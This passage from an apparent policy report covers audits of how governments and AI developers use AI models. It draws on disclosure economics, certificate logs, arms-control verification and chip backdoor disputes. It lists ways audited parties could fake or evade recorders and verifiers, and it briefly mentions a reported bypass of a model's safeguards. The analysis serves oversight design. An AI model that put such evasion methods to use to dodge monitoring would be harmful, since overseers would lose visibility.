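| Counting exemptions | No, because the prosecutor used no exemption | Only if the law had made the White House report each renewal |
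| Delayed disclosure | No, because there was no real order to disclose | Years later, if someone outside the White House had held a dated record |
| The system of Frankle and colleagues | Yes | No, because the NSA and the phone companies acted together |

The overseers' failure is the most worrying result. The White House told a few leaders of Congress and the presiding judge of the surveillance court about its warrantless surveillance program. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote his concerns to the vice president by hand in 2003 because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. None of them could block a search, as the Treasury's overseers can, and they could not legally have told the public. An overseer with clearance can learn of misuse, but to expose it they also need the right to report to someone the leader does not control.

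AI may make it easier to expose requests that a president wants to keep unrecorded. The phone companies only had to stay silent, but an AI supplier could run its models on attested servers that automatically post a numbered commitment for every request, including exempt ones. To avoid a record, the president would have to get the company to change the software or turn off the recorder, and either would leave a public trace. The president could get around this by having an agency run its own copy of the model, so the law would have to require the same recorder on government machines.

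## Dealing with selective adoption and making refusal costly

Unless a legislature is willing to require a recorder on every government machine, each government and company decides for itself whether to accept a use audit. The likely result is selective adoption, where they accept audits only for some actors, systems or claims, usually the ones that look good. Economists have a well-known argument that selective disclosure should not last, because people draw conclusions from silence. The argument works less well for governments and AI developers than for ordinary sellers, but it helps in working out how damaging refusal would have to be.

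### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or stay silent, but cannot lie. Cryptographic proofs put an AI developer in roughly this position, because it can withhold a proof but cannot forge one.

Suppose the conduct of AI developers is spread evenly from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Each developer knows its own score, and a free audit would prove it. The public assumes that any developer that declines the audit has the average score of those that decline. If nobody takes the audit, the public treats everyone as a 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by taking it. The remaining developers then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by taking it too. This continues until only the worst developer declines.

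Now suppose the audit costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the score. If everyone below some score *t* stays silent, the public assumes a silent developer scores *t*/2, the group's average. A developer that scores exactly *t* gets *t* − *c* by taking the audit and *t*/2 by staying silent, which are equal when *t* = 2*c*. If the audit costs 0.2, the 40% of developers that score below 0.4 stay silent, and the public can't distinguish a mediocre one at 0.39 from a terrible one at 0.01. If the audit costs 0.5 or more, nobody takes it.

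### Why powerful users of AI can stay silent

Use audits are burdensome, and an actor may have an innocent reason to decline one. Secrecy laws may prevent an intelligence agency from taking part even if it broke no rules, but an agency that broke many can give the same reason. An actor that doesn't need the public's trust also has little to gain from proving itself trustworthy.

The same model gives a rough idea of how much each problem matters.

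| Situation | Who takes the audit | Share that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The audit is free | Everyone but the very worst | 0% |
| The audit costs 0.2 | Those above 0.4 | 40% |
| The audit is free, but secrecy bars a quarter of actors, good and bad alike | Those above 0.33 among the rest | 50% |
| The audit costs 0.2 and secrecy bars a quarter | Those above 0.56 among the rest | 67% |
| The audit costs 0.2 and trust is worth half as much | Those above 0.8 | 80% |

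In the third row, half of all actors stay silent even though proof is free. The honest agencies that cannot speak raise the average honesty of the silent group, which makes silence safer for the others.

Even the best performers sometimes choose not to disclose their ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middle-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones did so to stand out from worse ones. A famous school presumably has enough applicants already. An army has even less reason to advertise, since it does not compete for customers.

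Better outside evidence doesn't necessarily make a government or developer more willing to accept an audit. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study several parties who could each reveal what they know to the same audience. Disclosure by one party can discourage the others from disclosing when revealing evidence is costly, and encourage them when concealing it is costly. The Pentagon and OpenAI, for example, both know something about how the military uses OpenAI's models. If an audit is expensive, each may prefer to leave it to the other, and a penalty for concealment could reverse this.

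A penalty *p* for staying silent also lowers the cutoff from 2*c* to 2(*c* − *p*). When *c* is 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 halves the silent group to 20%, and a penalty of 0.2 or more removes it. Even an actor that cares nothing for public trust will accept the audit once refusing is worse for it than being audited. So someone has to control something the actor needs and be willing to withhold it. The penalty would also fall on agencies that have good reasons for secrecy, so it is reasonable only if the audit offers them managed access or some other way to comply.

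### Crypto exchanges that proved their assets

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Other exchanges hurried to reassure their customers with "proofs of reserves," in which an exchange shows that it controls certain coins by signing a message with their secret keys. This is good evidence of what the exchange holds, but it does not show what the exchange owes, and an exchange that holds $10 billion is insolvent if it owes $12 billion.

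Some exchanges also published a cryptographic commitment to their customers' balances that let each customer check that the total included their own. An exchange could still leave out customers who were unlikely to check. The total did not cover loans from banks or other companies. An exchange could also borrow coins for the day of the test.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, hired the accounting firm Mazars. Mazars's report in December 2022 covered only bitcoin and gave no opinion on whether Binance could pay all its debts. Later that month Mazars paused such reports for all its crypto clients, citing concern about how the public understood them. The American audit regulator warned investors the following March that such reports do not address an exchange's liabilities.

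The exchange's customers had leverage because they could withdraw their money. But most of them could not tell a proof of assets from a proof of solvency, so an exchange could prove only its assets, which was easier, and still avoid many of the withdrawals that refusing would have caused.

The same trick is possible with use audits. A ministry could prove that all its logged tasks passed the test and say nothing about tasks that never reached the log, which are the equivalent of the exchange's hidden debts. A developer could offer an excellent audit of its customer service system but no audit of the model its executives use. To prevent this, whoever imposes the penalty has to specify in advance what must be proved, including which systems the proof must cover, and treat anything less as a refusal.

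### Browsers that rejected unlogged certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Dozens of companies, called certificate authorities, issue these certificates. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Somebody used it to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

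Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to public logs that allow additions but no deletions, and each log returns a signed receipt. The bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Google's Chrome browser began requiring receipts for one premium type of certificate in 2015, then for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018.

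The browser makers had nearly all the leverage. If a certificate lacked receipts from the public logs, Chrome showed visitors a warning page instead of the website, and no bank would pay for such a certificate. Complying took little work, since the certificate authority only had to send a small file to the logs. Some companies objected that the logs would reveal the names of their internal websites. They could run a private authority for their own machines, but browsers elsewhere would not trust its certificates.

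Certificate Transparency also came close to solving completeness, the weakest point of a use audit. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but browsers that check for log receipts will reject it, so the logs contain nearly every certificate a spy could use. Chrome requires receipts from more than one log in case a log operator cheats.

A government could copy this for AI agents. The tax, police and population registers could reject any agent's query that came without a receipt showing that the task was in the committed log. An official who kept a task out of the log could still look up the records by hand, but would find it much harder to reach the most sensitive data with an AI system. For this to work, the agencies that run the registers would have to be willing to turn away a minister's staff.

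### American audit inspectors in China

China, a powerful state, refused to allow American inspections of its accounting firms but later changed its mind. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, citing state secrets and sovereignty.

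In 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, which was listed in New York, admitted that it had invented sales. That December, Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban. In August 2022 China agreed to let the inspectors in, and by December the PCAOB reported that it had complete access.

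The terms included managed access. The inspectors chose which firms and audits to examine and could see the complete files, but they could not copy some kinds of sensitive information, such as personal data.

The United States had leverage because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Using it would also have hurt the United States, since those investors owned shares in the companies. Congress made the threat more credible by setting a deadline in law, so no official had to decide each year whether to carry it out. In late 2022, Congress shortened the deadline to two years.

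China's concession was partial. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as the cost of the listing, but their audit files were probably among the most sensitive. AI developers with the most to hide might likewise give up one market if that let them avoid a use audit.

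### What AI developers and governments need from others

Several groups could make refusing a use audit costly.

| What they could withhold | Who could withhold it | Where this might work | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Governments and large companies | Developers that need the business | A government's own use of AI |
| Insurance | Insurers | Companies whose lenders or customers require cover | States, which can pay for their own losses |
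| Chips | Chip makers and the governments that license exports | Buyers with no other supplier | The state that issues the licences, and chips already delivered |
| Markets | Regulators and stock exchanges | Developers that want foreign customers or investors | Armies |

The threat of losing a contract may not be enough to make a developer accept audits. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. A bank or a hospital group might have more influence over a smaller developer.

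Cybersecurity insurance offers a useful precedent. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers began requiring their customers' staff to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. An insurer could similarly ask a developer to log its internal use of AI. It would first need to know roughly how much abuse an audit prevents, and nobody has that data.

Stock markets may offer more leverage than either. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the American public. Listing rules already require financial audits and could also require a use audit, which a company seeking billions of dollars from investors would find hard to refuse. This rule would be easier to write before a developer has raised the money than afterwards.

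Withholding chips is the most forceful option. An exporting government could license chips only for data centres that have recorders, so a missing recorder would breach the licence. This would work only if the buyer depended on that supplier for new chips for years, because it could keep using the chips it already has.

### The American measures of June 2026

The US government tested its leverage over AI developers in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out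 cyberattacks. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

The government made participation easier before Trump issued the executive order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had objected to the 90 days. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes him calling the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases.

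Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed the government's power over developers by telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

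Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a safeguard against this method, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic also gave government partners more early access, agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and promised to report malicious activity. According to GovConWire, Anthropic's technical staff would support the government's pre-release tests.

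OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 model in the same month at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The government imposed the controls for reasons other than Anthropic refusing an inspection. But any developer thinking of staying out of the framework now knew that the government could take its best product off the market in a day.

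This is good evidence that a government can quickly get a frontier developer to provide access to its models. Refusal could cost a developer weeks of sales, while providing 30 days of access was a fairly small burden. But the government wanted access to learn what the models could do, and the promise to report malicious activity appears to be aimed at outsiders who abuse them, so neither the access nor the reports would reveal an executive's improper orders.

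The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no earlier case in which the department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not formally review the controls, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was necessary.

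For a use audit, the unpredictability of the penalty matters more than its legality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the decision rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders did not even know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

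A penalty encourages a developer to accept an audit only if accepting protects it from the penalty. In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department says it may bring the licence back if Anthropic breaks its commitments, which is a clear incentive. But the department says it may also do so "should circumstances change," which could mean almost anything. A developer that expects to be punished whatever an audit shows has little reason to accept one.

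### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows who signs up when there is no penalty for staying out. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed.

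Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign the call, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The two leading states in AI stayed out, much like the top business schools that did not disclose their rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, joined despite being leaders among companies. They may have thought the declaration required little that they were not already doing. In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and in ways consistent with existing arrangements. Both companies were already hosting embedded assessors or had agreed to. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

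The declaration's closest provision to a use audit is its call for independent oversight of developers' internal governance. It does not call on developers to show anyone what their executives tell the models to do, and it does not commit governments to opening their own use of AI to inspection. The Dutch version and the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

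In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for much more, in a text that the companies did not have to agree to. They wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

A developer can also choose among pledges. Executives signed an accord to police themselves after a White House meeting in September (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In December Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. A British foundation drafted them (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). With so many pledges available,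 observers learn little about a company when it declines one. They would learn more from its silence if there were a single standard audit that everyone knew it could take.

### Leverage over a leading state

Few outsiders can impose serious consequences on a leading state that refuses audits. The EU managed to apply such pressure over bank records because the US Treasury needed data that Europe could withhold. With AI, the best candidates are countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Call and make machines that advanced chip factories need. In theory, they could sell only to countries that accept use audits.

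The two countries probably would not try this against the United States. The most advanced Dutch machines contain American parts, and both countries depend on American military protection, so they could lose more than they gained by carrying out the threat, which makes it less credible. They would have more influence in a large group that agreed on the same condition, but each member would be tempted to make a separate deal.

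A legislature that controls the budget is better placed than most foreigners to press the government to accept audits, at least when the party in power cannot pass a budget alone.

A developer that the state protects is slightly easier to pressure. Suppose a government relies on a company's AI to track the government's critics. The officials who could withdraw the company's products, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's, would have a strong reason not to. Foreign customers and investors could still insist on an audit, and so could the company's staff. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days. A similar threat could force a chief executive to accept an auditor. Employees will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work.

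### Staying in after a bad finding

An audited party that has just failed will leave if leaving costs less than staying. For example, a developer would leave if a failed audit cost it $300 million in fines and lost contracts, but leaving before the result became final cost $100 million. Raising the fine for failing would increase the incentive to leave. The penalty for leaving has to be larger than the penalty for failing, and the result should become public even if the developer leaves.

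The Chinese audit inspections met these conditions fairly well. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined at two accounting firms. China did not shut the inspectors out, and that November the PCAOB fined the Chinese and Hong Kong branches of PwC a total of $7 million. Blocking inspections would have restarted the countdown to a trading ban for every Chinese company on American exchanges, while the findings mostly meant embarrassment and modest fines for the accounting firms. The PCAOB also keeps some criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. A use audit could allow a similar period for repairs, at least when the fault is carelessness.

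Symantec, once one of the largest certificate authorities, had no realistic way to leave the public logging system because it could not sell certificates that Chrome rejected. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission, and it made Symantec log all new certificates from the following June. Symantec stayed in the system, but investigators found more failures in 2017, and Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec sold the business that year.

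The person who decides whether a government or AI company leaves the audits may be the one whose misconduct they exposed. A minister who faces prison will leave however much that harms the ministry, just as Russia left New START's inspections when its leaders no longer valued them. Someone else should therefore make that decision, such as a company's independent directors or the whole legislature by vote. The penalty for leaving should also start automatically. For instance, if the nightly commitments stop arriving for a week, the registers could stop responding to requests from the ministry's AI agents without anyone having to accuse the minister.

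## Deciding who designs and controls the verifier

If a ministry's AI agents lose access to the registers whenever the nightly commitments stop, whoever runs the recorder can halt the ministry's work. Officials who accept the idea of an audit may reasonably object to that. Similarly, a developer might welcome a test from one auditor but refuse the same test from one it suspects of helping a competitor or an intelligence service. Anyone offering an audit therefore has to specify the equipment and the people as well as the rule.

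### Seven points of control

Several different parties may control parts of the same audit, and each part gives someone a way to abuse it.

| Point of control | How the audited party could weaken the audit | How the auditor could spy or coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule as code | Define the offence so narrowly that nothing meets it | Add a search for something else, such as an informant's name |
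| Making the chip | Have a friendly manufacturer build in a way to fake results | Have a friendly manufacturer build in a way to copy data out |
| Holding the signing keys | Sign a false statement about which program ran | Sign a spying program as though it were the agreed one |
| Running the computation | Switch the machine off when the sample looks bad | Keep a copy of the data, or learn from the machine's timing and power use |
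| Choosing and paying the auditor | Hire a lenient auditor and drop a strict one | Send someone whose real job is espionage, as the CIA did in Iraq |
| Approving updates | Block a repair that would close a loophole | Install a version that collects more |
| Publishing results | Bury a failure, or present a narrow pass as full clearance | Threaten to leak a finding unless the audited party gives something up |

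Updates are easy to overlook. Two sides may spend a year examining a program, and then a researcher may find a flaw in the software it runs on. Installing the repair at once means running code that one side has not checked, but checking it first gives attackers weeks to use the flaw. An agreement could require both sides to sign every update and let the audit pause for a fixed time, without penalty, while they read it.

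### What the host and the inspector each need to know

Weapons inspectors have struggled with the same problem for decades. Before an inspector can verify a nuclear warhead, the country that owns it (the host) has to let a machine examine it. The host must be sure that the machine will reveal only the agreed answer, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the machine. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, and whoever goes last could tamper with it.

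The host can protect its secrets with an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. But the more the barrier hides, the less evidence the inspector has that a yes is genuine, because a working device looks the same from the outside as one that always shows yes.

MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons for a host to take the inspector's worries seriously. The host will usually be the inspector on the next visit, and either side can veto a machine it doesn't trust. Neither reason helps a parliament much when it is auditing a ministry, because the ministry will never audit parliament in return and can avoid the audit without openly refusing it by vetoing every design.

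### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how to put plutonium from nuclear weapons under permanent international monitoring. The IAEA needed to confirm what was in a sealed container without learning anything that could help someone build a bomb. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets. They found none and settled for an information barrier.

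The device would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. A green light meant yes and a red light meant no, and the device disabled itself if anyone opened it. The parties chose not to verify that the plutonium came from a warhead, because this would have put more secrets at risk.

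The United States, Russia and the IAEA had more trouble agreeing on who should supply the equipment. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), if the IAEA had provided it, the Americans and Russians would have examined it using methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have had to make sure they had not altered it. If either country found something it disliked, it might have rejected the equipment without giving a reason, or never returned it. The three parties decided they would have to design, build and test the equipment together.

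The scheme never reached that stage. The experts reported in 2002 that no technical problem prevented it, but by then the United States and Russia both had new leaders. Shea says the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away." American and Russian laboratories kept improving the device, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have needed to authenticate it. Mayhew cites an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the whole scheme, low enough that cost was probably not the main obstacle.

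### Britain and Norway build a detector

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British could not share weapons secrets while designing the device. The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a prototype in 2009, according to a UK government presentation (2012). The device ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial parts. It measured the ratio of two types of plutonium and reported only whether the ratio passed a threshold. In 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland.

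The team wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code close to what the processor runs. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the team wanted to see which version was easier to authenticate. High-level code is easier to read, but another program has to translate it for the processor, so an inspector has to trust the translator too.

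In an exercise in December 2010, Norwegians played inspectors visiting a weapons laboratory in an invented country, and the British played the hosts. The hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't rule out that the hosts could fool the detector, and they couldn't work out a suitable way to inspect the site. A use audit has the same weakness, because an enclave can process a log correctly even if the log is false.

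Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that their device was a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. They found it complicated and slow to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guard it so that it stayed authentic.

### The zero-knowledge warhead test

In 2014 two physicists and a computer scientist proposed a test that uses an idea from zero-knowledge proofs to avoid recording the secret. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection equipment complicated and therefore harder to certify and authenticate.

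A machine fires neutrons through an object at a panel of detectors, which count how many get through. The counts form an image of the object, which is secret if the object is a warhead. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If the two sides have agreed on a final count of 5,000 everywhere, the host preloads 4,700 where a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through. When the object is genuine, every detector ends up at about 5,000, with chance variation of about 70, and the inspector sees only a uniform grey.

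The host could cheat by preparing a panel that matches a fake warhead. So the host has to present two panels and two objects, one of which is a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector then chooses at random which panel to use on which object. If the host has one fake and one false panel, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will pair them and miss the cheating. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. Physicists have since shown in the laboratory that this kind of measurement can work.

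Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's late choice, which adds confidence without exposing the measurement. But the test shows only that the objects match one another. Without a reference warhead the inspector has good reason to trust, the objects could all be identical fakes, or even empty containers.

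A failed test also leaks information. If the machine stops before any neutrons arrive, the panel displays the host's preloaded pattern, from which anyone can work out the warhead's image. Misalignments too small to notice in one test could add up to a leak over many tests. In a use audit, crashes and false alarms leak information too.

### Why none of them became routine

No treaty needed these devices. New START's inspectors only had to count the covered warheads, not prove that each was genuine. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports little progress on the 2014 test after the test was published, and little need for any.

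Mayhew describes a Catch-22 in which governments neglect the technical work while they see no prospect of an agreement, then have no tools ready when they do want an agreement. The governments in the Trilateral Initiative lost interest before the work was done.

Verifiers for AI have an advantage over warhead detectors because their development does not depend on a treaty. Banks and technology companies already pay for enclaves to protect their own data, although these commercial enclaves may not be strong enough for state secrets.

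### Crypto AG and Nvidia

Governments have good reason to distrust security equipment made by others. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and had it weaken many of the machines so the two agencies could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s and the CIA kept its share until 2018, but the public did not learn the full story until journalists published it in February 2020.

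Customers could confirm that a Crypto AG machine scrambled and unscrambled messages, but most lacked the expertise to find the weakness in its encryption. Swiss neutrality reassured them, so a seller's nationality is poor evidence that a verifier is neutral. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the machines and never bought them, so they avoided the weakness.

China has since questioned an American supplier about the same kind of risk. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's reasons, quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features and that American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Geopolitechs'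 *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

An Nvidia spokesperson denied it in a statement that Fortune (2025) published, saying the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that such features would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency for which the government would have held a spare key. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the spare key made people trust it less.

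In November 2026, Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could add the location tracking that a bill he cosponsors would require. He has nothing in writing from them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and that an industry group it belongs to had called the requirements "potentially infeasible."

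Being able to build a tracker doesn't show that Nvidia has hidden one, and the Chinese regulator's statement contained no technical evidence that it had. But a foreign government that relies on Nvidia's attestation has to trust both Nvidia and the government that can give Nvidia orders. A denial can't settle whether they deserve that trust, because a compromised supplier like Crypto AG would have issued the same denial.

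Nvidia objects to controls that users cannot switch off, and a verifier has to be such a control, at least while the agreement lasts. A verifier that only records will be easier to accept, because one that can also stop the chips is a kill switch that a hostile auditor could use. Any penalty should come from elsewhere, such as the registers that refuse to answer queries. Current enclaves also have known physical weaknesses, and Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the enclave in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

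### Equipment that both sides can check

Open designs are the simplest remedy. MacArthur and colleagues would bar each side from including any part that the other does not fully understand, and they want documents detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could publish the design and offer large cash prizes for finding flaws, because even the United States and China working together might miss something. But an intelligence service that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it. An open design also doesn't show that the manufacturer followed it.

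Random selection helps with that. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the machine together and make several copies. The host examines all of them. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The host is therefore the last to examine the machine in private before the measurement, but the inspector still gets a fair sample of the copies the host has handled.

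Suppose there are ten copies and the host secretly rigs some. The host succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles only clean ones. If the inspector dismantles one copy, the host's best plan is to rig five, which works about 28% of the time. If the inspector dismantles three, the best plan is to rig two, which works about 13% of the time. Dismantling more than three helps less, because the host can always rig one copy and hope the inspector uses it.

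This works only if dismantling a machine reveals the rigging, and with advanced AI chips it may not. Harack and colleagues explain that these chips have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to check them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either. Random checks might catch a scheme that required altering thousands of chips, but in some systems a single altered chip could expose the data that all the others process.

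Rival states could get around this by supervising the manufacture of the chips together. Chip makers would resist, because their methods are among their most valuable secrets. A more practical option is to leave the fast chips untrusted and put simpler devices around them to check what goes in and out. Microscopes can still map some older kinds of chip completely. Those chips are much slower, but a device that only records and encrypts traffic may not need the newest chips.

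If two sides cannot agree on one verifier, each could build its own. They would run both machines on the same records and accept a pass only if both report one. To fake a pass, a ministry would then have to corrupt the auditor's machine as well as its own. This protects the auditor better than the ministry, whose secrets would go through a machine that the auditor built. Both machines should therefore sit in a sealed room that lets out only the final answer. Using two recorders would also reduce the danger of a shutdown, because the registers could keep answering queries for a week if one recorder failed.

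A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard applies the idea of the sealed room to international agreements. It must still be in some country, which could seize it if the agreement collapsed. Designers of warhead detectors had a similar worry and decided that the machine should hold no secrets when it is off. The same rule could apply to a neutral data centre if it stored only the commitments and the prover kept the records.

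### Testing the equipment before a treaty

Rivals can start working on a verifier together long before they agree on any limits. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose methods went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system, started work in 1976. It ran worldwide trials of seismic monitoring in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, the year before diplomats finished the treaty. Its task was easier than verifying AI use in one respect, because a seismometer records ground motion and reveals little about what happens inside a laboratory.

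Daley wants AI trials to run in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. If publishing a method would help cheats, a panel that both sides trust could release only its conclusions and its confidence in them.

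The participants would not need to risk real secrets. One team could play a ministry with an invented log that contains planted violations and the names of fictional informants. A second team would audit the log, and a third would try to extract the names from whatever the auditor receives. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Such trials can give two states high confidence in a machine that both have tried hard to break, even if they have almost no trust in each other.

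### Choosing and paying the auditor

People still have to run the verifier, read the flagged tasks and report the result. AI developers now choose their own evaluators. Several proposed American laws would keep that practice but have the government license the evaluators.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes these plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would report to federal officials. Connecticut has passed a law creating a trial in which the state may approve up to five auditing organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered developers stronger protection failed this year. Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than officials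 do and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

AI Frontiers objects that the developers would typically select and pay these auditors, giving them a financial reason to go easy on the developers. There is good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

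A public body is the obvious alternative. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need deep access to a model, and that private firms handle most audits of security and management under public supervision. The study did not measure which system works best.

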